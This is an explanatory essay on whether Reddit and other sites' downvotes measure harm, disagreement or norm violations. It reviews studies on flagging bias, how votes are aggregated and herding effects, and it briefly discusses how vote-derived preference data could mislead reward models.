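# Do community downvotes measure harm or disagreement?

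## What a downvote is, and three things it could measure

A downvote is a one-click negative vote on a post or comment in an online community. It is usually anonymous, and most sites do not ask for a reason. On Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of topic forums (subreddits), the software subtracts downvotes from upvotes and displays the result beside each comment as its score. Readers use scores to decide what to read, researchers use them as an easy measure of bad behaviour, and some developers have trained language models on them. Whether these uses make sense depends on what voters mean by a downvote, and the people who run and study these sites disagree about that.

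Two invented comments in a subreddit for car enthusiasts both have a score of −6. One courteously argues that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. The other tells a fellow member, "I know which street you live on, so watch yourself." The threat could frighten someone out of their home, while the argument for road charges has hurt nobody and most readers there just think it is wrong. If the score measures something, it could be harm, dislike of an opinion, or a breach of what this group expects of its members.

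### How Reddit counts votes

Every Reddit comment starts at a score of 1 because the site automatically upvotes it on the author's behalf, as Datta and Adar note in *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018). Each reader can then vote once, up or down, and can switch later. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8.

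To make manipulation harder, Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, not its separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, and alters that score slightly ("fuzzing"), according to Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*. Fuzzing aside, a comment at −6 has drawn seven more downvotes than upvotes from people other than its author. That could mean seven downvotes and no upvotes, which looks like a small consensus, or 107 downvotes and 100 upvotes, which looks like a quarrel.

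Votes also have consequences, whatever the voter had in mind. Posts with high scores rise to the top of the page. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes may disappear from view, depending on the reader's settings, as the Pew Research Center explains in its glossary of Reddit terms. The author's karma, a public reputation number that follows a user across the site, goes up with upvotes and down with downvotes, in PsyPost's summary. The link is loose: Android Authority points out that one downvote does not cost exactly one point of karma, because Reddit runs the votes through a formula of its own. (Some subreddits switch the downvote off altogether.)

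Most Reddit users rarely get comment scores below zero. Datta and Adar examined all public Reddit comments from 2016 and found that 79.2% of commenters had at least 90% of their comments upvoted. The automatic first upvote probably inflates that figure, since a comment that nobody else voted on would still count as upvoted. Even so, a negative score is unusual enough to seem informative.

### What the button is for

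According to Blumer and Kleinberg, Reddit asks people to vote on whether a comment "contributes to conversation" and fits the topic of its subreddit, but nobody enforces this rule, and users sometimes vote on whether they agree. MakeUseOf tells readers in its guide to Reddit etiquette that the downvote is "not intended as an 'I disagree' button" and that they should save it for content that is low-quality, off-topic or otherwise out of place. By that standard, users should not have downvoted the comment about road charges.

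Reddit's official test for a downvote is whether a post contributes to the conversation, not whether it is harmful. A pasta recipe in a car forum fails that test but endangers no one. If every voter followed the etiquette, scores would measure relevance and quality, and voters would downvote both the recipe and a threat.

By contrast, Hacker News, a forum for programmers run by the startup investor Y Combinator, has accepted downvoting for disagreement. Its founder, Paul Graham, posting there as pg around 2009, told users that "downvotes have always been used to express disagreement", and he had elsewhere called it acceptable to use the arrows for agreement. He added that users seemed not to downvote a comment they disagreed with if its score was already low enough. Graham was speaking from experience and gave no figures, but if he was right, the difference between −4 and −40 on such a site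 may reflect when voters stop more than how strongly they object. Another user in the thread complained that people who see unpopular opinions punished will stop expressing them. Hacker News also restricts who may downvote, currently to users with at least 501 karma, so its scores reflect the views of established members more than those of passing readers.

The large social platforms have mostly moved towards private dislikes. In February 2025 Instagram was testing a button beside comments, which its head, Adam Mosseri, described as a way for people to signal that they "don't feel good about that particular comment". MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Dislike' Button* reports that there is no public count, though Instagram may later use the signal to move comments down. In October 2025, Bluesky's *Progress Update* announced a coming test of private dislikes, mainly to personalise the feed of the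 person who presses the button, with a smaller effect on the ranking of replies. The company listed a new model for detecting toxic, spammy, off-topic or bad-faith replies as a separate project, so it evidently did not expect dislikes to identify such replies.

X began showing some users a thumbs-down on replies on 18 March 2026, according to NDTV (2026). Pressing it opens a menu of five reasons, which Social Media Today lists: not interested, incorrect or misleading, AI generated, spam, and "Report post". When X was still called Twitter, it tested a down arrow and found that most people who clicked it thought the reply was offensive, irrelevant, or both, according to MacRumors' *Twitter Expands Downvote Button Test Worldwide* (2022). X's menu is an attempt to separate such reasons, which a single arrow cannot do. YouTube, which no longer shows the public how many dislikes a video has, removed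 the dislike button from its short videos in June 2026. When users reported in October that it was vanishing from ordinary videos too, Google replied that it had moved the button into a menu, but only on people's own uploads, according to Schenck's *Put down your pitchforks — Google's not hiding YouTube's dislike button* (2026).

X's menu also blurs the difference between a downvote and a flag. A flag is a report to moderators that a comment breaks the rules, and a moderator removal is the deletion of a comment by a person or tool with authority to enforce those rules. A downvoter need not think the comment breaks any rule, and nobody reviews the vote before it counts. If X added up its thumbs-downs without looking at the reasons, it would count bored readers together with people reporting abuse.

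Removals also make votes harder to study. Datta and Adar mention that removed comments are missing from the Reddit archive they used. Some of the worst comments therefore probably never enter the data, and researchers who want to know how voters treat threats may find few to examine.

A thumbs-down to a chatbot looks like a downvote, but it is one person's rating of an answer to their own request, usually with no audience and no running total. They may press it because the answer was false, too long, or rude, or because the chatbot refused to help with something dangerous. In the case of a refusal, the harmless answer gets the negative rating.

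### Harm, toxicity, disagreement and norms

Harm means damage to a person or group, for instance through threats, harassment, hate or dangerous false advice. It doesn't depend on whether readers object. For example, a regular on a home-remedies forum might politely recommend a supplement at a dose that can destroy the liver. The post could put someone in hospital even if it breaks none of the forum's rules and everybody thanks the person who wrote it.

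Toxicity is a rating of how rude, hateful or aggressive a text is. Many studies take it from Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. Blumer and Kleinberg used its "severe toxicity" score, which covers very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments and others "very likely to make a user leave a discussion". They explain that Jigsaw tried several terms for problematic text and found that the people labelling its training data agreed most readily on "toxic". That is a good reason to expect consistent labels, but it does not show that the labels measure harm. Some critics find the term too vague to mean anything, and others think it lets people avoid talking about radicalisation or hatred of particular groups. A text can also be toxic without doing harm. Two old friends on a football forum that encourages banter may call each other worthless idiots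 after every match and enjoy it, and a classifier would probably rate the exchange highly.

Disagreement is a reader's rejection of the opinion in a comment, whatever the comment's tone or consequences. The comment on road charges is a case of disagreement alone, provided the car forum allows debate about policy. In *Linguistic Characterization of Divisive Topics Online*, Beel, Xiang and colleagues (2021) build on a similar distinction between divisive topics and contentious conversations, because people can have a good discussion about gun control. They collected 3,138 Reddit conversations about abortion, climate change and gun control, and labelled a conversation contentious if its share of upvotes fell in the bottom quarter. As a check, they tried a second label, the ratio of positive to negative sentiment in the text. The two labels differed so much that they concluded the methods measure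 different phenomena. The votes were on whole posts, and neither label measures harm, but the result is a reason not to assume that a mixed vote means hostile language.

A community norm is an expectation, written or not, about what people may say in a group and how they may say it. Someone who posts a dog photo in a forum for cat pictures breaks a norm without hurting or insulting anyone, and without expressing an opinion that others could disagree with.

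### Three readings of a low score

Blumer and Kleinberg come closest to reading downvotes as a sign of harm. They assume that a community probably judged a comment antisocial if it got more downvotes than upvotes, and they use the percentage of such comments as a second measure alongside toxicity. In 123 million comments from about a million Reddit users, the two measures behaved alike in some ways. The most prolific commenters had the highest averages on both. As people stayed longer, both measures fell among those who joined early in Reddit's history and rose among those who joined later. The change from falling to rising came around 2013 for toxicity and 2015 for downvotes.

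This supports the harm reading only weakly. Averages over users and years can move together even if the classifier flags different comments from the ones voters downvote. Most of the change over time also disappeared when Blumer and Kleinberg counted only comments with more strongly negative scores, which is odd if those are the most antisocial ones. Toxicity is also only a partial proxy for harm.

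On Graham's reading, downvotes measure disagreement, so a low score means that an opinion is unpopular with the people who saw it, whether or not the opinion is also harmful.

Datta and Adar interpret votes as rewards and punishments based on local norms. They called a subreddit a user's "social home" if more of the user's comments there ended up upvoted than downvoted, and an "anti-social home" if the reverse was true. They counted only subreddits where the user had commented more than ten times in 2016. Of 1,166,315 users with over 100 comments that year, 23,409 had at least one home of each kind. About 82% of these users had only one anti-social home, so they were not trolls who misbehave everywhere.

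That is consistent with downvotes measuring norm violations, but does not establish it. The study did not compare identical texts, and the same person may write differently in two subreddits. More seriously, Datta and Adar use downvotes to define what counts as breaking a norm, so their results cannot show whether downvotes measure norm violations.

The readings do make different predictions, at least in their pure forms:

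| Reading | Civil minority view | Harmful view that the majority shares | Same text in two communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Few downvotes | Many downvotes | Similar scores |
| Disagreement or unpopularity | Many downvotes | Few downvotes | Different scores where opinions differ |
| Group norms | Many downvotes only where norms exclude the view | Many downvotes only where norms forbid it | Different scores where norms differ |

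The harm reading is the easiest to test because it predicts that people will downvote dangerous advice even when it is popular, and will rarely downvote polite dissent. It predicts similar scores for the same text in different places only if the likely harm is also similar. A drug dose, for example, could be harmless when posted among doctors but harmful when posted among teenagers.

Telling disagreement from norms is harder. Datta and Adar's idea of a norm covers the content of a message as well as its manner, and a forum where everyone holds the same opinion may come to treat that opinion as a rule. The most useful cases are those where a forum's norms protect opinions that most members reject. For example, a debate forum's members might mostly oppose nuclear power but pride themselves on giving the other side a hearing. If they downvote a well-argued case for reactors, disagreement is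 the better explanation. Norms are the better explanation if they leave that post alone but downvote a lazy insult aimed at the nuclear industry. Real scores probably mix all of these motives, since people can downvote the same comment for different reasons. The question is then how much each motive contributes, and in which communities.

### Preference pairs, reward models and harmlessness signals

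The same ambiguity arises when developers train a language model on people's judgements. They often start with preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for which was preferred. For example, someone asks whether they can mix bleach with another cleaner. One response warns them about toxic gas, the other says yes, and an annotator picks the warning.

Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. In the usual method, if responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores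 highly.

A harmlessness signal is any data or score that developers use to teach a model to avoid harmful responses. Preference pairs can supply one if the annotators were judging harm, but the label alone doesn't show whether they were, because it records only which response was preferred. Suppose a developer makes pairs out of forum comments and treats the higher-scoring comment as preferred. A joke at +40 would then be preferred to both the threat at −6 and the polite case for road charges, and the reward model would learn to score the joke higher in both pairs.

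## Why a reader presses the button

Researchers have studied why readers downvote or flag comments by reading what users write about voting, and by showing people versions of a comment that differ in only one way. The experiments are better evidence about motives, because rude comments on a live site also tend to differ from polite ones in topic, author and opinion. But the larger experiments measured flags or ratings of rudeness, and very few measured downvotes.

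### What users say downvotes are for

Some subreddits hide the downvote arrow, and their members often argue about it. Yarosh (2017), in a workshop project with Stuart Geiger and Tom Wilson, searched a Reddit archive for variations on the phrase "disabled downvoting" and found eight subreddits that had discussed and made this change. In February 2017, four still hid the arrow and four had brought it back, one after ten hours.

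The most telling complaint was that people used downvotes to mark differences of opinion, for example about a music genre, or to carry on personal disagreements, rather than to mark irrelevant posts. Members of very active subreddits also complained about readers who "blanket downvote" new posts, which made the posts disappear from the front page before anyone saw them. These readers aren't judging the content, so their votes don't fit any of the three readings. Members of small communities thought they could manage without downvotes, and members of creative groups, such as one for writers of young-adult fiction, worried that downvotes made the community feel negative.

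Opponents of the change replied that members shape a subreddit by voting, and that they need a way to mark spam, irrelevant posts and false ones. Some also dismissed the change as pandering to people who want "safe spaces". The objection about false posts is partly about harm, because such posts can be dangerous. Threats and harassment were not among the main objections, perhaps because members expected moderators to deal with them.

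Some of the four subreddits that restored the downvote arrow had hidden it only as an experiment or a temporary measure. Others found that readers could still downvote with a keyboard shortcut or on a phone, so hiding the arrow stopped only some voters. Another solution was to keep the arrow and display rules for using it, for instance that it marks irrelevant content and not personal opinion. The members who wanted this evidently thought a reminder would change how people voted, but Yarosh did not test whether it did.

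Somebody in each of these eight subreddits was already unhappy about downvotes, so the subreddits are probably not typical. Their members were also mostly describing other people's votes, and someone who has just lost points for a comment has an obvious reason to blame disagreement.

Datta and Adar give a longer list of what may prompt a downvote: a harmless breach of the rules, an off-topic comment, a non-conforming viewpoint, a low-effort post such as a meme, a repost, or truly malicious behaviour. They add that newcomers collect downvotes before they learn the rules, and that hostile subreddits sometimes send "brigades" to vote down comments, whether targeted or picked at random. Only malicious behaviour clearly involves harm. Datta and Adar warn against reading a downvote as a global measure of quality. Their list is sensible, but they did not ask voters, and it doesn't show how common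 each reason is.

### Readers with two buttons

If people use the downvote for disagreement and the flag for harm, they should behave differently when they have both buttons than when they have only the flag. Disqus, which runs comment sections for newspapers and other sites, noticed that many users flagged comments they disagreed with when there was no dislike button. After a comment section added a negative rating button, flagging fell considerably. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, reported this in *Online comment moderation* (2013). Kalch and Naab (2017) cite the report in *Replying, disliking, flagging* and conclude that users know the difference between disliking and flagging.

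That seems right, but it also means that the meaning of a flag depends on the site, because some flags on a site without a dislike button only express dislike. The observation is also a before-and-after comparison for which Kalch and Naab give no figures, and page design affects how often readers flag. When the New York Times redesigned its comment section, the share of comments flagged as abusive in a typical month dropped from 4.6% to 1.2%, according to the Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*. The new design hid the flag button until the reader moved the cursor over a comment, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the comments improved that much.

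Kalch and Naab then ran an experiment that recorded both responses. They distinguish impoliteness, such as insults, vulgarity and other bad manners, from incivility, which is content that threatens democracy, denies people their rights or stereotypes social groups. (Many other researchers call both incivility.) By their definitions, a polite comment can still be uncivil. Incivility in this sense is closer to harm than impoliteness, which is a matter of tone.

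The researchers recruited 160 people in Germany and analysed 157 responses, excluding three people who never read comments. The convenience sample was mostly well educated, with an average age of 26. Participants read a news article about Raif Badawi, a blogger whom Saudi Arabia had sentenced to 1,000 lashes, followed by three comments. The third comment came in four versions, and each participant saw one. All four condemned the sentence and attacked Arab Muslims for tolerating it. In the two civil versions, the writer wanted the politicians responsible and the silent bystanders taken to court. In the two uncivil versions, the writer wanted the politicians stoned and executed in public, and offered to whip and shoot the bystanders. The civil and uncivil demands each appeared once in polite language and once with obscenities and insults.

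Participants could like, dislike, flag or reply. About 32% disliked the comment and 29% flagged it. Of those who saw an impolite version, 43% flagged it, compared with 16% of those who saw a polite one. Impoliteness also raised the share of replies criticising the language from 6% to 20% and lowered the share arguing against the opinion from 32% to 13%, so people were more willing to debate a polite writer. Impoliteness had no significant effect on dislikes, and incivility had no significant effect on any of the responses.

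So flags, which should be the better measure of harm, rose with the swearing but not with the call for executions. Kalch and Naab conclude that readers often fail to recognise an attack on people's rights as a problem. Their own check on the materials suggests a less gloomy explanation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the uncivil versions 5.25 for incivility and the civil ones 4.80, a much smaller gap than for impoliteness (6.71 and 4.34). Even the civil versions called for every silent Arab to be prosecuted, so the experiment compared bad content with somewhat worse content. With about 39 people per version, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

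The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to Muslims. Kalch and Naab report that the impolite versions attracted extra flags only from readers with positive or moderate attitudes. The same readers were more likely to dislike the polite call for violence than the other three versions. Among readers hostile to Muslims, neither pattern was statistically significant.

This description overstates the evidence that a reader's opinions affect both buttons. For the comment that was impolite but civil, the estimated increase in flagging (in log-odds) was 0.83 among the less hostile readers and 0.89 among the more hostile ones. The second estimate is slightly larger but less certain. For dislikes of the polite call for violence, the estimate fell with hostility, from 0.97 to 0.31, but a direct test of whether attitudes changed the effect gave p = 0.26. None of the equivalent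 tests for flags or dislikes was significant. It is plausible that attitudes matter, but the experiment was too small to show it.

Few participants both flagged and disliked the comment. Of the 157, 46 flagged it and 50 disliked it. The correlation of −0.20 between the two implies that only about eight people did both, compared with about 15 expected by chance. If people on real sites behave the same way, some readers will flag a vile comment without downvoting it, so it could end up with a better score than a comment that is only annoying.

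The correlation is weak. The mock site had also told participants to flag comments that discriminate or provoke, and to use like and dislike to state their opinion. So the experiment shows that people can separate harm from disagreement after reading an explanation, but not that they do so unprompted.

### Flagging abuse of one's own side

Researchers have run much larger experiments on flags. In *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) ran five of them with paid participants in the United States. In each, people read a news story and then a feed of invented comments, 24 of them abusive and 24 mildly critical. Abusive comments included a call to hang a party's supporters and a description of them as vermin. A typical critical comment was that the party focuses on the wrong issues.

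The design separates the effect of a comment's wording from the effect of its target. In the first experiment, half the participants saw comments about Democrats and the other half saw the same comments about Republicans. Both halves included supporters of each party, so the same insult was aimed at some readers' own side and other readers' opponents. The next three experiments did the same with views on vaccination, climate change and abortion. The last experiment also covered abortion but put comments about both sides in the same feed.

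| Topic | Participants | Abuse flagged | Criticism flagged | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 316 | 47.1% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| Vaccination | 316 | 52.4% | 1.6% | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Climate change | 320 | 52.5% | 2.5% | 56.5% | 48.6% |
| Abortion, one side per feed | 319 | 59.6% | 3.6% | 65.4% | 53.7% |
| Abortion, both sides in one feed | 310 | 58.5% | 3.5% | 60.4% | 56.6% |

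This is good evidence that flags measure harm. Participants flagged abuse 46 to 56 percentage points more often than criticism, while the side being targeted changed the rate by only 4 to 12 points. They rarely flagged even criticism of their own side, which many of them presumably disagreed with. In the climate experiment, they flagged only 4.6% of it, though that was about nine times the 0.5% rate for criticism of the other side.

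The bias is still real, because only the name of the group changed. In the party experiment it came entirely from Republicans, who flagged 54.9% of abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of abuse aimed at Democrats. Democrats flagged 46.1% and 45.6%, respectively. In the final experiment, both sides of the abortion debate showed bias, so the party result doesn't establish that only one side of American politics is biased. Supporters of abortion rights flagged abuse of their own side more often (63.1% against 56.8%) but treated criticism evenly. Opponents of abortion treated abuse evenly but flagged criticism of their own side more often (6.9% against 3.4%).

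The bias was smallest when both sides appeared in one feed. Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing abuse of both groups reminds readers that both suffer it. They may be right, but different people took part in the two abortion experiments, so the comparison between them is loose.

The results leave some doubt about what participants were reacting to. The abusive comments mix threats of violence with obscene insults, and the flagging rates combine the two. A person who flags only foul language would have produced much the same totals as a person who flags only threats, and Kalch and Naab's results give reason to suspect that foul language prompted many of the flags. Participants also left about half the abuse unflagged, despite instructions to look for it, so the absence of a flag is poor evidence that a comment is harmless.

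Real comment sections also contain far more criticism than abuse. Suppose 100 comments out of 10,000 are abusive, the rest are mildly critical, and a reader flags them at the rates from the party experiment. That reader would flag about 47 abusive comments and 129 critical ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would be on critical comments, even though the reader is about 36 times as likely to flag an abusive comment as a critical one.

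None of this carries over directly to downvotes, mainly because of the instructions participants received. Enock and colleagues reminded them that platforms let people report posts that break community standards, such as hate speech, and asked them to flag comments that they found offensive and would normally want to report. The question was therefore about harm, or at least offence. Reddit doesn't ask downvoters that question. Someone who finds a criticism of their party stupid but inoffensive has no reason to flag it under these instructions, but may well downvote it if they think of the arrow as a way to disagree.

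The setting also differed. Participants had no dislike button, and the Disqus observation suggests that some might have used the flag to express disagreement. They rarely did, probably because the instructions worked well. Participants also could not see other people's votes, which ruled out herding, where readers follow the votes already visible.

### The same comment aimed at a different camp

Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Partisan Bias of Perceived Incivility and its Political Consequences*, give reason to think that many biased voters sincerely see the comments they downvote as ruder, rather than knowing they are civil and punishing them anyway. They ran two survey experiments in Hong Kong, where supporters of the localist, pro-democracy and pro-establishment camps were deeply hostile to one another.

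In the first experiment, 587 people who identified with one of these camps read a news story and two comments attacking either their own camp or an opposing one. Some saw civil disagreement, for example that the camp's claim was unconvincing because the camp had no evidence. Others saw one comment accusing the camp of lying and another swearing at it. Participants rated how uncivil, impolite, unnecessary and disrespectful each comment was on four seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

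Uncivil wording raised the average rudeness rating by 1.11 points, and aiming the comments at the reader's own camp raised it by 1.32. In Liang and Zhang's simplest model, civil disagreement scores 2.79 when aimed at an opposing camp and 4.11 when aimed at the reader's own. Swearing and accusations of lying aimed at opponents score 3.90, so people found polite disagreement with their own side about as rude as abuse of the other side. In the second experiment, which had 611 participants and compared accusations of lying with swearing, the target had an even larger effect, 1.70 points.

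The partisan bias was greatest among people who found it easy to rate how rude the comments were, and it was no longer significant among the 52 or so who found it hardest. Apparently, people can feel certain that a comment is rude and still be influenced by partisanship.

This makes voters' own explanations harder to use. Twitter found that most people who clicked its down arrow thought the reply was offensive or irrelevant. They may have been honest, but some of those replies may have been offensive only to someone on the other side of the argument. A menu of reasons like the one on X can separate bored readers from offended ones, but it can't separate offence at the tone from offence at the opinion if the reader experiences them as the same thing.

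Participants in Hong Kong rated how they perceived comments and did not vote on them. One of the four scales, for how unnecessary a comment is, also comes close to measuring whether the reader agrees with it. In Hong Kong the target mattered slightly more than the wording, while in the American experiments by Enock and colleagues it mattered far less. This is partly because the American abuse was more extreme. Another reason may be that people need to be quite sure before they report someone to a moderator, so a mild criticism of their own side can seem ruder than it is without seeming reportable. A downvote takes much less conviction. If so, downvotes should be more partisan than flags, though this is a guess that would need testing.

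### Agreement, civility and actual downvotes

An experiment that varied agreement and civility separately and counted downvotes could test whether readers are reacting to disagreement or incivility, but there appears to be no published example. *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (Rosenberg, 2025) comes close to varying the two separately, in a survey experiment with different levels of incivility and disagreement in news comments. Incivility alone made readers angrier and more anxious than incivility combined with disagreement. However, the study measured behaviour through forms of participation such as adding a like, and found no evidence that these were related to incivility or disagreement. Kalch and Naab did record dislikes, but all their comments were so extreme that no reply defended them, so their study offers little basis for comparing readers who agreed with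 readers who didn't.

*Incivility and Political Identity on the Internet* (Rains, Kenski and colleagues, 2017) provides observational data on thumbs-down ratings. The study covers 2,428 comments on 32 political articles in the Arizona Daily Star, a Tucson newspaper, from October and November 2011. The researchers counted a comment as uncivil if it contained name-calling, vulgarity, an accusation of lying or other disparaging language, which includes much of what Kalch and Naab call impoliteness. About a fifth of the comments were uncivil by this definition.

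Uncivil comments got 1.24 times as many thumbs-down as civil ones, but also 1.17 times as many thumbs-up. A score that subtracts one from the other, as Reddit's does, could therefore hide much of the reaction to incivility. The commenter's politics made a bigger difference. Comments by people whose screen name or picture marked them as conservative got 1.69 times as many thumbs-down as everyone else's. Civility made little difference for these conservatives. The model estimated 7.5 thumbs-down for their civil comments and 8.1 for their uncivil ones, compared with only 5.3 for other people's uncivil comments. Comments by recognisable liberals did not get significantly more thumbs-down.

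This is what we would expect if downvotes measure disagreement, but the study did not hold the text of the comments constant. The conservatives may have posted different arguments, or worse ones. The coders also recognised them by things like flags, weapons and Tea Party references, and people who advertise their politics this way may not write like other conservatives. Moderators had already removed nearly 2% of the comments, probably including some of the nastiest.

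The Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat let readers rate separately whether they agreed with a comment and whether it was well argued, according to Goodman's *How best to manage online comments*. Data from such a system could show how often readers find a comment well argued but disagree with it. Neither rating would measure harm well, because a well-argued comment can recommend a dangerous dose.

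An experiment on downvotes would therefore need to vary a comment's tone, whether the reader agrees with it, and whether its advice is dangerous. Researchers could write a polite and a rude version of a case for road charges, and show each to supporters and opponents of the charges. They could also write two comments recommending a supplement that the readers already like, one at a safe dose and one at a dangerous dose, with the danger stated in the news story above so that readers can notice it. If opponents of road charges downvote the polite case and fans of the supplement don't downvote the dangerous dose, disagreement is the better explanation. If fans downvote the dangerous dose and opponents don't downvote the polite case, the harm explanation is much stronger than the existing evidence suggests.

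## How single votes add up to a score

Readers vote one at a time, but other people usually see only the total. Even if every voter had a clear reason, the total would also depend on how many readers with each opinion saw the comment, how many of them voted, and whether they looked at the existing score first.

### What subtraction throws away

A comment with 2 upvotes and 7 downvotes has a score of −5. So does a comment with 500 upvotes and 505 downvotes.

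Formulas that use both counts treat these comments very differently. Stack Overflow (2009), a question-and-answer site for programmers, described one on its blog, based on mathematics that Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. It treats the votes as a sample and estimates how low the true share of upvotes could plausibly be. If p is the share of upvotes among n votes, the bottom of the 95% range is

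(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

This gives about 6% for the first comment and 47% for the second, so a site that sorted by it would put the second far above the first. Reddit's default order for comments, "best", also depends on the ratio of upvotes to downvotes, as Glenski and Weninger (2016) explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Reddit shows the public only the difference between upvotes and downvotes. A popular browser plugin used to show both counts beside each comment, until Reddit withdrew the counts in 2014. According to The Daily Dot, a Reddit employee explained that fuzzing added fake downvotes, which made the site look more negative than it was, especially on very popular posts.

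Reddit does give one clue to a split vote, a dagger beside "controversial" comments, which have many votes and a roughly equal share of upvotes and downvotes. *X-Posts Explained* (Guimarães and Weikum, 2021) counted these comments, and comments with scores of −4 or lower, which Reddit hides by default. Its samples came from 2016 and 2017 discussions in four subreddits, on US politics, world news, relationships and football. Across the samples, 451,183 comments had the marker and 369,569 had the low score, but only 67,026 had both. So about 85% of the controversial comments had scores above −4, and about 82% of the low-scoring comments were not marked as controversial.

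The marker would distinguish the two comments at −5, but it doesn't show the counts or why people disagreed. Guimarães and Weikum conclude that controversial and heavily downvoted comments generally result from a polarising topic, an off-topic remark, or the mention of a particular footballer or club, rather than from trolling. Their evidence is indirect, because nobody labelled the comments as trolling or not. They trained a classifier to predict from the first four comments in a discussion whether a controversial or heavily downvoted one would follow, and found that emotional tone mattered little. They also left out comments whose text had been deleted. Blumer and Kleinberg likewise found that, of the measures they tried, controversiality behaved least like toxicity. It hardly differed between the most and least active users.

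Subtracting downvotes from upvotes also leaves out how strongly people feel. The car enthusiast who reads "I know which street you live on" can cast only one downvote, the same as a passer-by who finds the comment dull. If 30 other members think the threat is a joke and upvote it, the comment gets a high score even though the person best placed to judge the harm voted against it.

### When one camp is larger

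Suppose 1,000 people read a forum, of whom 800 belong to a majority camp and 200 to a minority. In each camp, 10% of readers upvote a comment whose view they share, and 5% downvote a comment whose view they reject. Two members post equally civil comments, one for each side. Leaving out the authors' automatic upvotes, the results are:

| Comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the majority view | 80 | 10 | +70 |
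| States the minority view | 20 | 40 | −20 |

The two camps are equally tolerant. People in both are twice as likely to upvote a comment they agree with as to downvote one they disagree with. The minority comment still scores below zero because four times as many people disagree with it as agree.

With these voting rates, if a share s of the 1,000 readers agrees with a comment, its score is 100s − 50(1 − s), or 150s − 50. The score is negative only when fewer than a third of readers agree. In a forum split 60 to 40, a comment expressing the minority view would get +10. If readers were as ready to downvote as to upvote, any comment that fewer than half of them agreed with would get a negative score.

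Suppose the majority comment includes an insult, which makes another 3% of all readers downvote it. Its score drops from +70 to +40, but that is still 60 points higher than the civil minority comment's score. The insult would have to make another 6% of readers, or 60 people, downvote the comment before the two scores were equal. In this forum, scores are a reasonable guide to which of two comments is ruder when both express the same opinion, but a bad guide when the opinions differ.

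The rates are invented, and real camps may differ in how readily they vote. If minority members voted twice as often as in the example, the minority comment would get 40 upvotes and 40 downvotes. Its score of zero would reflect how readily the camp votes as well as its size.

### Few readers vote

There isn't much good data on how many readers vote. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb for social media that 90% of users only look, 9% edit or vote, and 1% post new content. They suspect that voters are even rarer on Reddit, but say that their data doesn't show this directly. In their data, most comments never get a vote, and at least half of posts end with a score of 2 or less.

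When only a few people vote, one or two keen members can decide whether a comment counts as "downvoted". Many scores near zero therefore give almost no information about what readers thought. This also affects studies that treat all comments with more downvotes than upvotes alike, because a single hostile reader can be enough to put a comment in that group.

### Votes that follow earlier votes

Comments with good early scores tend to get good later ones. This may be because voters copy each other, or simply because the comments are good. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran an experiment on a social news site. They randomly gave some comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone, so any systematic difference in the later votes must come from the false vote.

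The false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The false downvote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in a blog post called *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers added downvotes of their own while others corrected it with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out. Both kinds of false vote drew attention to a comment and attracted more votes. But there was little sign that the false votes attracted different kinds of voters, so Taylor thinks at least part of the effect came from readers changing their opinion of the comment.

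Glenski and Weninger found almost the reverse of this pattern for comments on Reddit. If the original pattern were universal, it would help people who use negative scores, because readers would correct many unfair downvotes and the main errors would be inflated scores for comments that happened to get early upvotes. Between September 2013 and January 2014, the researchers' software picked a new post and a new comment every two minutes and randomly gave each a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

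| Experiment | Effect of a false upvote on the final score | Effect of a false downvote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a social news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No significant effect |
| 93,019 Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| 96,486 Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | No significant effect | −37% |

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), by members of the same team, had already reported that false votes pushed the scores of Reddit posts both up and down.

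The most likely explanation for the difference is the order in which readers saw the comments. The site in the first experiment sorted comments by time, so a false vote changed the number beside a comment but not its position. On Reddit, votes also affect position, and readers see only the top 200 comments unless they ask for more. Glenski and Weninger suspect that one early downvote can push a comment in a large thread out of sight, where nobody is likely to correct its score. Many readers may never have seen the downvoted comments, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that readers agreed with the false downvotes.

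The −37% figure is also less reliable than the size of the experiment suggests. It compares averages, which depend heavily on a few very popular comments. The software was also supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but the data contains 35,704 comments with a false upvote and only 28,952 with no false vote, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The paper gives a larger total, 128,316, for the same experiment. If comments dropped out of some groups more than others, the groups may not be comparable. The post experiment doesn't have this problem, and its false downvotes had a much smaller effect.

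Voters don't seem to notice the influence. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

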